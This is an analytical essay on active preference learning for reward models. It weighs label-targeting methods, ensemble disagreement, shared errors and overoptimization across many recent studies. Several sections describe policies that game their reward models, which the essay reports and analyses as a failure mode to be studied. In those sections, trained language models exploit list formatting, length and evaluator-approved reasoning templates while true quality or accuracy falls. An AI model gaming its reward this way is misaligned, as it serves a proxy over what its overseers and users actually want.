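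*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* shows how many labels targeting can save under these conditions. It considers d comparisons that have no features in common, so labeling one gives no information about the others. In all but one of them the scores differ by 1, and in the last they differ by a small amount ε. An existing active method, which minimizes overall uncertainty, spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The paper's method stops labeling a comparison once the confidence interval for that comparison excludes a tie, and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

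Both methods stop when they have the right winner for every comparison in the pool, so the theory compares only how many labels they need to get there. It also assumes that the true reward has exactly the form the learner fits. For another of its algorithms, the paper shows that if the true score differences stay within a fixed limit, the leading term in the label count is within a constant factor of the minimum that any equally reliable method needs.

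In experiments on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, the simpler method predicted preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random choice. The test pairs were a random fifth of the same dataset. The paper leaves open how a reward model's performance affects the language model trained with it.

### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, reports large label savings on language models. A small model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the system chose two for a simulated rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. The ensemble was ten small networks on top of Nano's frozen internal features. For each test prompt, the team used the learned reward to pick the best of 100 responses, without retraining Nano.

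The most efficient method, double Thompson sampling, picks an ensemble member at random and takes the response that it scores highest. It then keeps picking members at random until one scores a different response highest. This directs labels towards responses that might be the best. The method needed about 3,000 labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. Another method, which chooses the pair on which the members' predictions vary most, did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it collects information whether or not that information helps to find good responses. For example, it might refine the score of a response that earlier labels had already shown to be poor.

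All the curves appeared to level off, with double Thompson sampling the highest. This would count against a common end point if random labels had been able to build up, as the efficiency argument requires, but the program kept only the latest 3,200 labels for training. Learners that always train on 3,200 labels can level off at different heights depending on whether those labels are random or well chosen, even if they would agree after training on all the labels.

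*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to full RLHF. The policy was a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the 200,000 training prompts covered subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. A simulated rater, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, compared one pair of responses for each prompt. The team tested four training methods.

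| Method | Source of the responses | When the policy changes | How it chooses a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the labels | At random |
| Periodic | Policy from the last retraining | Every 25,600 labels, retrained from the start | At random |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 labels | At random from 16 responses |
| Information-directed | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Highest variance among 16 responses |

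Sixteen responses make 120 pairs. For each pair, 100 output heads predict the probability that the rater will choose the first response, and the system sends the rater the pair for which the heads' predictions have the highest variance. Each head sums the outputs of a fixed random network and a trainable one. The fixed networks keep the heads different until training on labels corrects them. Together the heads add well under 5% to the model's parameters.

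In one example of how the rule selects pairs, the prompt asks for the sentiment of a remark about drinking water. The pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, while the pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair could teach the reward model little except a preference about wording. Random choice will send some such pairs to the rater, so avoiding them saves labels.

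The information-directed method matched offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. That tenfold saving combines the gains from online training and from targeting. Unlike offline training, online training uses labels on the current policy's responses, updates the policy continually, and adds a small positive constant to the training signal, which prevents the collapse in performance that earlier online methods suffered.

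Only the step from online to information-directed training adds targeting. That step also gives the reward model a more complex output layer, but the same layer did not improve the other methods, so the difference between online and information-directed training is a fair measure of what targeting adds. Asghari and colleagues plot a curve for each method and describe the gains from both steps as enormous, but they give a number only for the total, which is the product of the two gains. If online training alone had needed 50,000 labels (an invented figure), it would account for a factor of 4 and targeting for a factor of 2.5. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration in language models reported gains of two to five times, and some experiments with online preference training have found that random choice does about as well as targeting.

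The targeting in this study is also narrow, because every method labels one pair per prompt. A prompt on which two plausible rewards would diverge gets no more labels than any other. Asghari and colleagues list selecting prompts as future work.

They measured performance by comparing each policy's responses with the starting model's on 1,000 held-out prompts from the same collection as the training prompts. The simulator that had supplied the labels also judged the responses, so a policy that exploited flaws in the learned reward would lose points. But the test included no unfamiliar kinds of prompts and did not measure the reward model's accuracy. It therefore has the same limit as the win rates that Singhal and colleagues plotted. The study is good evidence that online training and targeting together save labels, but it does not test misgeneralization.

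Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, in which a million labels would match offline training on a billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here a is the number of labels at which the policy matches the starting model, and b sets how quickly it improves after that. If both methods had the same b, the saving would be the same at any number of labels. For it to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be roughly twice as large for the information-directed method. The 1,000-fold figure also requires the offline curve to hold up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the experiment. In the formula, both methods approach a win rate of 1 as n grows by assumption, so the fitted curves can't be evidence that they reach the same end point.

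### When a better learner leaves less to save

How much targeting saves also depends on how well the learner uses its labels. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks. Each method started with eight labels and could request 60 more from a pool of 150,000 pairs of clips. A program generated the labels from the true reward and got roughly 5 to 15% of them wrong. They scored each method by how well its reward model predicted held-out comparisons, averaged over the course of learning.

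With an ensemble of five networks, choosing questions by information gain beat choosing them at random by 0.12 on this measure. With Zhou and Biyik's method, which tracks uncertainty over a small set of directions in which the network's weights can vary, the advantage was 0.01, small enough to be due to chance. Their method beat the ensemble by 0.05 when both used targeted labels, so their method with random labels beat the ensemble with targeted labels by about 0.04 on average. In these tests, switching from the ensemble to their method helped more than adding targeted labels to their method.

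Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the learned rewards. Policies from all the targeted methods performed about the same, at or slightly below those trained on the true reward. This would make sense if all selection methods eventually learned similar rewards, but the comparison doesn't include random selection. The tasks also come from the D4RL benchmarks, where Shin and colleagues replaced the reward with zeros and found that policies often still did well.

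Results outside preference learning suggest that the saving is often modest. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, studied models trained on few labels. Active selection improved results by only 1 to 4% over random choice, while training on altered copies of the labelled examples, or on unlabelled data as well, improved them by up to 60%. Active selection still helped when they added it to these techniques, and they recommend it as a last step.

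### What changes under a fixed budget

Defenders of the identification argument can accept the claim about the common end point and still object that no developer reaches it. A developer can afford a limited number of labels and deploys whatever reward model they produce. If targeting finds rare distinguishing cases within that budget and random selection does not, the targeted model misgeneralizes less at deployment.

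The earlier CoinRun example had one distinguishing case per 1,000 comparisons, ten candidates for each label and an ensemble that contained both rewards. Suppose the reward model learns to reward the coin once its labels include 20 distinguishing cases. The number 20 is invented, but any fixed requirement gives the same pattern.

| Labels | Distinguishing cases with random choice | Distinguishing cases with targeting | Which reward model is right |
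|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | Neither |
| 5,000 | 5 | 50 | Only the targeted one |
| 50,000 | 50 | 500 | Both |

With between about 2,000 and 20,000 labels, the model trained on targeted labels behaves correctly when the coin moves, while the model trained on random labels runs past it. In this range, saving labels and improving generalization are the same thing. A supporter of the efficiency view can reply that 15,000 more random labels would remove the difference. That is true, so for a developer who can afford them, targeting only saves labels.

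The reply is less practical when distinguishing cases are rarer. If one comparison in a million is a distinguishing case, 200,000 random labels, the number in the DeepMind offline run, have an 18% chance of including at least one. Scoring millions of candidates with an ensemble takes computing time but no human attention, so targeting might still find some. The random learner would eventually reach the same reward, but it would need more labels than anyone has the budget to collect.

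*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) values feedback in a way that suits this reply. The paper defines the information gain of a new piece of feedback f, given existing feedback F, as

IG(f) = I(F) − I(F ∪ {f})

where I measures how uninformative the feedback is for the purpose that the reward has to serve. Because the learner has to choose f before seeing the answer, the paper recommends the feedback that is most informative whatever the answer turns out to be. A learner that has removed more of the relevant ambiguity after 5,000 labels is better off at that point, even if another learner would catch up later.

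The two claims therefore imply different results only when the budget is large enough for random selection to match targeted selection, or when the two methods would produce different reward models no matter how many labels people supplied.

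## The case that targeting misses shared and confident errors

The arguments so far assume that the comparisons most worth labelling are the ones on which ensemble members disagree. Critics of ensembles doubt this, because members that all make the same mistake do not disagree about it. This problem is larger when the members share more of their errors.

### Shared error and private error

Write the score that ensemble member j gives to a response as

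score_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the response's true quality, c is an error that all members make, and u_j is an error that only member j makes. Suppose both kinds of error average zero over many responses and vary independently, with variance S for the shared error and P for the private ones. Averaging the scores of K members leaves c untouched, while the private errors partly cancel. The mean squared error of the average score is therefore

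S + P/K

Disagreement is the variance of the members' scores on one response. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change how far apart the scores are, so c has no effect on disagreement, which equals P on average. (This is the usual sample variance, which divides by K − 1. Dividing by K gives a slightly smaller figure.)

If S and P are both 1, five members have an error of 1.2 and a disagreement of 1. Twenty members reduce the error to 1.05, and no number of members can bring it below 1. Disagreement doesn't measure this remaining error. The table compares three ensembles of five members, where each member has a mean squared error of 2 on its own.

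| Shared variance | Private variance | Error of the average score | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The ensemble with the most disagreement has the most accurate average, and the one with no disagreement has the least accurate.

If shared and private errors vary independently across comparisons, the comparisons with the most disagreement have, on average, no more shared error than randomly chosen ones. Targeting then directs labels at private errors, most of which averaging would have removed anyway, and reaches shared errors only as often as random choice does. It reaches more of them if all the members tend to err together on the same unfamiliar comparisons that divide them, and fewer if their shared errors are concentrated where they agree, so measurement is needed to determine which case holds.

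A shared error is hardest to detect when it is also confident. If all five ensemble members give the wrong answer a 55% chance, a rule based on disagreement would skip the comparison, but a rule based on a single model's uncertainty, like the one Tamkin and colleagues used, would still select it. If all five give the wrong answer a 95% chance, both rules would skip the comparison.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions or outside information, no formula based on the ensemble's scores can detect an error that every member shares. Suppose every member scores a long answer 2 points above a short one. The long answer may really be 2 points better, or the two may be equally good and every member overrates length by 2 points. The scores are identical in both cases. A person's label is outside information, but something other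 than the scores has to direct it to the right comparison, such as a random draw or a deliberate search for exploits.

### Where shared errors come from

One cause of shared errors is the pretrained model that all ensemble members start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

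To rule out differences in the labels, they then trained their own reward models on both families with the same comparisons and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma, and even then, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen differed from both. Whichever leaning one considers the error, every member of an ensemble built only on Gemma would share the same leaning, so the members would not disagree about it.

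The ensemble members also learn from the same labels. Suppose the politer answer happened to be the more accurate one in most of a few thousand comparisons. Every member can then learn to reward politeness. Training each member on its own random sample of the labels, as Christiano and colleagues did, helps little, because a coincidence that is present in hundreds of labels will appear in nearly every sample.

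Some patterns are also easier to learn than others, regardless of a network's starting weights. Both members of Lee and colleagues' ordinary ensemble learned to recognize the background of a photograph instead of the bird.

Shared shortcuts do the most damage far from the training data. Suppose, with invented figures, that five reward models learned from answers of up to ten sentences, and that each model adds between 0.09 and 0.11 points per extra sentence. When comparing a ten-sentence answer with a five-sentence one, they predict a 61 to 63% probability that people will prefer the longer answer. When the longer answer has 100 sentences, all five predictions exceed 99.9%. If people would hate the 100-sentence answer, all five models make the wrong prediction with high confidence. The range of their raw score differences has grown from 0.1 to 1.9 points, but their predicted preferences have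 converged. Vote variance and information gain are calculated from the predicted preferences, so both are close to zero.

### Errors in the labels themselves

A person who saw the 100-sentence answer would reject it, so a label could correct that error. Other errors come from the annotators themselves. If they favour longer or more flattering answers, every member of the ensemble learns that preference from their labels. Suppose annotators choose as if length were worth 0.3 points more than it deserves. They then pick the longer of two equally good answers 57% of the time. As the labels accumulate, every member converges on the same undeserved 0.3-point bonus, whichever comparisons the developer selects. Targeting might only reduce the number of labels needed to reach that bonus.

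Random labeling mistakes are less serious than shared ones. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, a comparison that should come out 90 to 10 comes out 70 to 30. The better answer still wins most of the time, so enough labels will reveal it. A preference that annotators share, such as a taste for longer answers, can change the winner. If they give the longer answer a 0.3-point bonus, it beats an answer that is better by 0.2 points, and more labels only make the wrong result more certain. To correct this, developers have to change the annotators or the way they work, for example with clearer instructions.

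### Five pretrainings, twenty-five reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much sharing a pretrained model contributes to shared errors. At each of three sizes, they pretrained the T5 language model five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained each pretrained model as a reward model five times, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar comparisons, the 25 were almost equally accurate. At the largest size (three billion parameters), they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

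The reward models differed much more once the team used them to select outputs. One model chose the best of 64 summaries for each post and scored its choices 2.88 on average. Reward models from the same pretraining scored those choices 2.63, and reward models from other pretrainings scored them 2.35. If 2.35 is the best estimate of the true score, the first model overrated its choices by 0.53 points, and the models from the same pretraining shared more than half of that error.

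The team then built ensembles of five reward models, from either the same pretraining run or different ones, and averaged the models' scores. The table shows the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen response above the starting policy's ordinary output.

| Chosen by | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
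| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

For summaries, an ensemble that varied the fine-tuning seed gained 2 points over a single reward model, and one that varied the pretraining seed gained 4.7. For the assistant's answers, most of the gain came from varying the fine-tuning seed alone. Because the larger reward model had trained on the same labels as the others, a language model that had not seen those labels also served as a judge. Its judgments also favored the pretraining-seed ensemble for summaries, but showed no significant difference between the two ensembles for the assistant. They also showed more overoptimization in policies trained by reinforcement learning.

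Several exploits survived even in the more diverse ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against it, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. On a second task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The individual members rewarded the same changes, so averaging their scores couldn't prevent them.

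Comparing these outputs with the labels helps separate the causes. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, which suggests that the annotators had no general preference for lists and that the error arose in learning. Preferred summaries, however, were slightly longer than rejected ones, and reinforcement learning amplified that preference until the summaries were far longer than typical labeled examples. New labels from the same annotators might stop summaries from growing that long, but they would still reflect the annotators' slight preference for length.

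Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Training a policy moves its outputs into regions where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The experiments used ensembles only to score responses, so they don't show which examples targeting would have selected for labelling. They do show that all members can share errors that change a policy's behaviour.

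### A more favourable result

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, obtained much better results with a less diverse ensemble. They trained five reward models from the same pretrained model on the same labels, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They used a larger reward model, with seven billion parameters, instead of people to supply the labels and judge the results.

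When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved final quality by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Overoptimization stopped entirely in this setting when the ensemble used either its members' lowest score or their mean score minus a multiple of the variance. With reinforcement learning, these cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered its final performance.

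The simulation left out some of the errors that ensembles can't fix. The same model labelled the comparisons and judged the results, so the judge would not count a systematic preference in the labels as a fault. The flipped labels were random mistakes that ensemble members fitted differently, as shown by much higher disagreement from the start. Much of the added error was therefore specific to individual members, and averaging reduces this kind of error while disagreement reveals it. Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one member does not overrate a bad response. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human labels for the summarization and assistant tasks, describe their conclusions as more negative than those of Coste and colleagues.

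Theory offers some support for ensembles too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if a reward model is close to the true reward on the starting policy's outputs, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward. The paper uses this result to explain why averaging reward models reduces exploitation. But averaging cancels only errors that differ between the models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on mathematics problems against several evaluators improved at first, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Its outputs had settled into reasoning templates that most evaluators approved, although the solutions were wrong.

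### Offsets and errors that depend on the response

Some errors have no effect on which response wins. Afrin and Shihab divide a reward model's score into three parts:

r_j(x, a) = q(x, a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, a)

Here x is the prompt and a is the response. The offset b_j(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, while e_j(x, a) depends on the response and includes both shared and private errors. A reward model that adds 2 points to every answer about cooking still ranks any two answers to a cooking question in the same order, but one that adds 2 points to every list can rank a worse answer above a better one.

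Offsets between reward models' scores can still mislead targeting. Two models that differ by 3 points on every answer to a prompt seem to disagree strongly when a developer compares raw scores, yet they predict the same preference for every pair. Preference labels can't remove the offset because comparisons identify only differences in reward. Eisenstein and colleagues met the same problem when combining scores and added a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. Measures based on predicted preferences, such as the one Asghari and colleagues used, avoid the problem.

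Errors that depend on the response become more costly as a system searches through more responses. Suppose it picks the highest-scoring of n responses. Afrin and Shihab show that its score will exceed its true quality, on average, by at most

b̄ + √(2v ln n)

where b̄ is the ensemble's average offset on the prompt and v is the variance of its average response-dependent error. The bound assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. With S and P both 1, five members, no offset and 32 responses, it comes to 2.9 points. Adding members without limit lowers it only to 2.6, while removing the shared error lowers it to 1.2. With 12,500 responses, the five members' bound rises to 4.8.

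Afrin and Shihab also estimate how many independent reward models an ensemble of K models is equivalent to. If ρ is the average correlation between members' errors, the estimate is K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ). In the example with equal variances, ρ is 0.5, so five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent models. The four real reward models they measured, from three families, were equivalent to about 1.5.

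That figure may be too low. The researchers measured errors against another reward model, and they show that random errors in that model look exactly like an error shared by all the ensemble members. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they could check final answers exactly. Choosing among 32 attempts with five reward models gave the right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing with one, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. So the ensemble helped modestly, on problems that the policy rarely solved.

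### Making the members more diverse

Defenders of targeting reply that the amount of shared error depends on how developers build the ensemble. More varied members turn some of the shared error into private error, which disagreement can reveal. If shared error S falls from 1 to 0.5 and private error P rises from 1 to 1.5, each member is as inaccurate as before, but the error of a five-member average falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and disagreement rises from 1 to 1.5.

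The more diverse ensembles in the pretraining-seed experiment chose better responses, which supports this reply. The results of Christian and colleagues suggest going further and mixing families of pretrained models. An ensemble that included both Llama and Gemma would disagree on some value questions where an all-Gemma ensemble would be unanimous. However, the four reward models that were worth about 1.5 already came from three families, so mixing families doesn't guarantee different errors.

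*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) builds variety into a single reward model instead. It makes eight copies of some of the model's internal layers, keeps one active for all text, and routes each piece of text to a few of the other seven so that they can specialize. After training, the copies are merged into one network. Fu and Xue compared this design, on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, with ensembles of four reward models trained with different seeds. Versions that used four or six specialized copies at a time generally led to better policies than the ensembles. Policy quality still declined after its peak, but it stayed well above the result with an ordinary reward model. The larger reward model that judged quality had trained on the same preference labels, so the test could not reveal errors in them.

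Diversity among reward models can't remove a bias in the labels, because every model has to fit those labels. These studies also don't show whether diversity improves targeting, since they used the more varied reward models only to score responses, not to select comparisons for people to label. Lee and colleagues combined diverse heads with targeted labels and saw large gains, but their task was classifying photographs.

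### Corrections that spread

Defenders of targeting can also argue that a label may correct errors it wasn't chosen to correct. Each ensemble member uses the same weights for many comparisons, so a label on one disputed pair can change its predictions on pairs where the members agreed. A small worked example shows when this would work.

Suppose five reward models score answers by adding points for accuracy and length. Length shouldn't count, but all five give the longer answer the same bonus. They differ only in the points they give for accuracy, which range from 0.1 to 0.9. In each comparison, people choose an accurate answer over an inaccurate one. The table shows the range of probabilities that the models assign to that choice.

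| The accurate answer is | Length bonus of 0.5 | Length bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 40–60% | 5–11% |
| The same length | 52–71% | 52–71% |
| Longer | 65–80% | 96–98% |

With the small bonus, the members' predictions vary most when the accurate answer is shorter, so targeting selects that comparison first. The person's choice then lowers every member's length bonus. Targeting corrects the shared error even though it was meant to settle a disagreement about accuracy. With the large bonus, the members are confidently wrong when the accurate answer is shorter, and their predictions vary most when the lengths are equal. Labels on those pairs carry no information about the bonus, so the shared error remains. On this reasoning, the reply works for mild shared errors but fails for the confident ones that critics worry about most.

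Some evidence suggests that labels can correct shared errors indirectly. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on general preference data and tested how they scored one-word answers to questions about value. As training went on, the model built on Gemma raised its scores for words about individual achievement, and the one built on Llama raised its scores for words about relationships. But the experiment used large numbers of ordinary labels, so it doesn't show that targeted labels correct such errors faster than random ones.

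Afrin and Shihab ran a small pilot with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it either on prompts where an ensemble of reward models showed high disagreement or on the same number of random prompts, and repeated the comparison with three seeds. Choosing by disagreement raised the score from a separate reward model by 0.023 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, which is too wide to show a benefit or rule one out. The ensemble's average score also supplied the preference labels, so any error that all its members shared went into the training data. Testing whether targeting helps correct shared errors would require labels from people, on an ensemble with a shared error that the researchers had already identified.

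## The case for spending scarce human judgement on disputed comparisons

Defenders of targeting can admit that it misses some shared and confident errors and still recommend it, because people can judge only a small share of the comparisons that training produces, and every way of choosing that share misses something. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on about 20,000 prompts with four responses to each. Four responses make six pairs, so even this small run produced about 120,000 comparisons. A person who spent a minute on each would need 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

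### What a label is worth

A label does most good when it contradicts the reward model. If the model already ranks two answers as a person would, the label changes it only slightly. The value of labelling a comparison is therefore roughly

value = P(the reward model is wrong) × cost of leaving the error in place

If all errors are equally harmful, labels should go where errors are most likely. Disagreement helps find those cases if it picks out errors more often than chance, even if it does so unreliably.

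Suppose, with invented figures, that a reward model gets 500 of 10,000 comparisons wrong. The 1,000 comparisons on which the ensemble disagrees most contain 400 of these errors, and the remaining 9,000 contain 100 confident errors. The developer can pay for 1,000 labels. If the developer labels the most disputed comparisons, they will find 400 errors. If they label 1,000 comparisons at random, they will find about 50, of which 40 are disputed and 10 are confident.

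Labelling comparisons at random can still be better than targeting disputed ones if confident errors do more harm. If a confident error does w times as much harm as a disputed one, targeting removes the equivalent of 400 disputed errors and random choice removes the equivalent of 40 + 10w, so random choice is better when w exceeds 36. This threshold is the error rate among disputed comparisons (40%) divided by the rate among the rest (1.1%). It falls quickly as disagreement becomes a worse guide to where the errors are.

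| Errors among the 1,000 most disputed | Errors among the other 9,000 | Found by targeting | Found by random choice | Random choice wins if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 400 | 50 | 36 |
| 250 | 250 | 250 | 50 | 9 |
| 100 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 2.25 |
| 50 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 1 |

In the third row, four-fifths of the errors are confident, yet targeting disputed comparisons still finds twice as many errors as random choice. But random choice is the better use of the budget if a confident error does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a disputed one.

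### Why a confident error may cost more

Training a policy can make w large. The usual training objective rewards a policy for high scores and penalizes it for moving away from where it started. The policy that does best on this objective produces each response in proportion to

starting share × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, training multiplies the odds of a worse response against a better one by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the worse one winning.

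Suppose a policy gives a bad answer to a prompt 1% of the time and a good answer otherwise. If the reward model gives the bad answer a 55% chance of beating the good one, training multiplies the bad answer's odds by 1.2, and the policy then answers badly 1.2% of the time. If the reward model gives it a 99% chance, the odds rise 99-fold and the policy answers badly half the time. The confident error adds more than 200 times as many bad answers as the uncertain one, far above the break-even figure of 36. Halving the penalty raises the two rates of bad answers to 1.5% and 99%.

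This effect depends on the policy producing the bad answer in the first place. If it does so once in a billion attempts, multiplying the odds by 99 still leaves them at about one in ten million. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give some evidence on how often ordinary training reaches severe errors. They trained a policy against a reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. The policy produced a response that scored above average on the first reward model but near the bottom on the larger one for only about 3% of prompts. A policy trained to look for such responses found one for 93% of the prompts. So the reward model had many severe errors, but ordinary training rarely reached them in this setting.

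If the ensemble labels the comparisons on which its members agree, as in Singhal and colleagues' system, its confident errors become training data and can do further damage. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained language models on mathematics problems, treating the most common of a model's own eight answers to each problem as correct. Performance rose at first and then collapsed, while the majority answers grew less accurate. When they left out the problems on which the majority was wrong, performance held steady.

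### Referring uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues compared sending uncertain pairs of responses to a stronger judge with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Their eight-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 6,766 human-labelled pairs, reads both responses together and predicts which one people would prefer. Its output layer estimates epistemic uncertainty from how far a new pair lies from the training data, so the method needs only one model instead of an ensemble. Pairs above an uncertainty threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons at length before it answers, and the reward model decides the rest.

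The team tested both methods on two benchmarks for reward models, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Many comparisons in RM-Bench pair a correct answer with a wrong one written in a more appealing style. With no referrals to the judge, the reward model was right on 87.3% of RewardBench and 68.0% of RM-Bench. When the judge decided every comparison, accuracy was 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench.

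| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, random referral | Accuracy, referral by uncertainty | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 6 |
| RewardBench | 43% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 8 |
| RM-Bench | 11% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 2 |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 3 |

Referral by uncertainty did better than random referral in every row. The last column gives a rough estimate, for this reward model, of how many times as harmful errors on the less uncertain pairs would have to be for the two methods to break even. On RewardBench, for example, sending the most uncertain 43% of pairs to the judge gained 4.3 points, and sending the other 57% as well would have gained only 0.7 more. The gain per pair was about eight times as high among the uncertain pairs, so random referral would win if errors on the other pairs were more than eight times as harmful. On RM-Bench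 they would have to be only two or three times as harmful, so targeting could lose its advantage there if optimization makes confident errors even moderately more harmful.

RewardBench's safety comparisons were the one category where random referral did better than referral by uncertainty, by 91.6% to 90.0% at the largest budget. This suggests that the reward model had low uncertainty on many of the pairs it got wrong. The reversal may be chance, though, because referral by uncertainty led by 92.7% to 91.6% on RM-Bench's safety comparisons.

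Uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. With 24% of RewardBench pairs referred, the whole evaluation took 540 seconds with targeting and 361 seconds with random choice. The reward model accounts for 107 seconds of each total, so each uncertain pair took the judge about 1.7 times as long as a random one. Random referral could send 43% of pairs to the judge in the same 540 seconds, but it reached 89.1%, compared with 90.6% for targeting. Targeting therefore did better for the same time as well as for the same number of calls. If disputed comparisons also take people 1.7 times as long as the others, the break-even cost in the invented example falls from 36 to about 21.

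The team did not retrain the reward model on the judge's verdicts, so each verdict settled only its own comparison. The experiment therefore shows where a stronger judge is most useful, but not what a reward model would learn from labels on those cases. The judge was also a language model, not a person. Policies trained with the mixed rewards gained little from targeting. With about 18% of pairs referred to the judge, they won 29.8% of comparisons on a set of difficult prompts, against 28.5% with random referral.

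### When uncertainty is a poor guide to value

Uncertainty was much less useful in the mathematics experiments of Wang and colleagues, who could obtain true answers to 20% of the problems and used majority votes for the rest. One method chose the problems on which a model's attempts were most scattered, as measured by entropy. Another chose those where the true answer would change the training signal most. The second method is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the answers beforehand, but it shows how much there is to gain from choosing well.

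| How the researchers chose problems | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Most scattered answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| Largest true effect on training | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Largest predicted effect on training | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |

The figures are average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. Choosing problems by scatter did about as well as choosing at random. Choosing by true effect did better on the two larger models, and on logic puzzles with the smallest one. On those puzzles it reached 14.7%, compared with 6.4% for random choice and 4.1% for scatter. The method in the last row trains a small classifier to predict a label's effect before requesting it. It also discards problems whose majority answer looks wrong but which don't seem worth a label, so its lead does not come only from choosing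 labels well.

A small calculation shows why scatter can mislead. In this kind of training, the signal for each answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues measure a label's effect as the distance between the signals with and without it:

gap = √Σ (aᵢ − ãᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the signal for answer i under the true label and ãᵢ is the signal under the majority vote. Suppose five of a model's eight attempts give one answer and three give another. If the majority is right, the gap is 0 and the label changes nothing. If both answers are wrong, the gap is 2.8, and if the minority is right, it is 5.7. A score based only on the 5–3 vote is the same in all three cases.

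These labels were answers that a program can check, and the variation came from one model's attempts rather than from several reward models. The result still weakens the general argument for targeting uncertain cases, because it shows that uncertainty about a case does not guarantee that labelling it will help.

### Random checks

The simplest way to look for confident errors is to label some comparisons on which the ensemble agrees. If the developer in the invented example labels a random 300 of these 9,000 comparisons, the expected number of confident errors found is 3.3, and the chance of finding at least one is more than 96%. The remaining 700 labels, used on the 1,000 disputed comparisons, reveal about 280 errors if errors are spread evenly among them.

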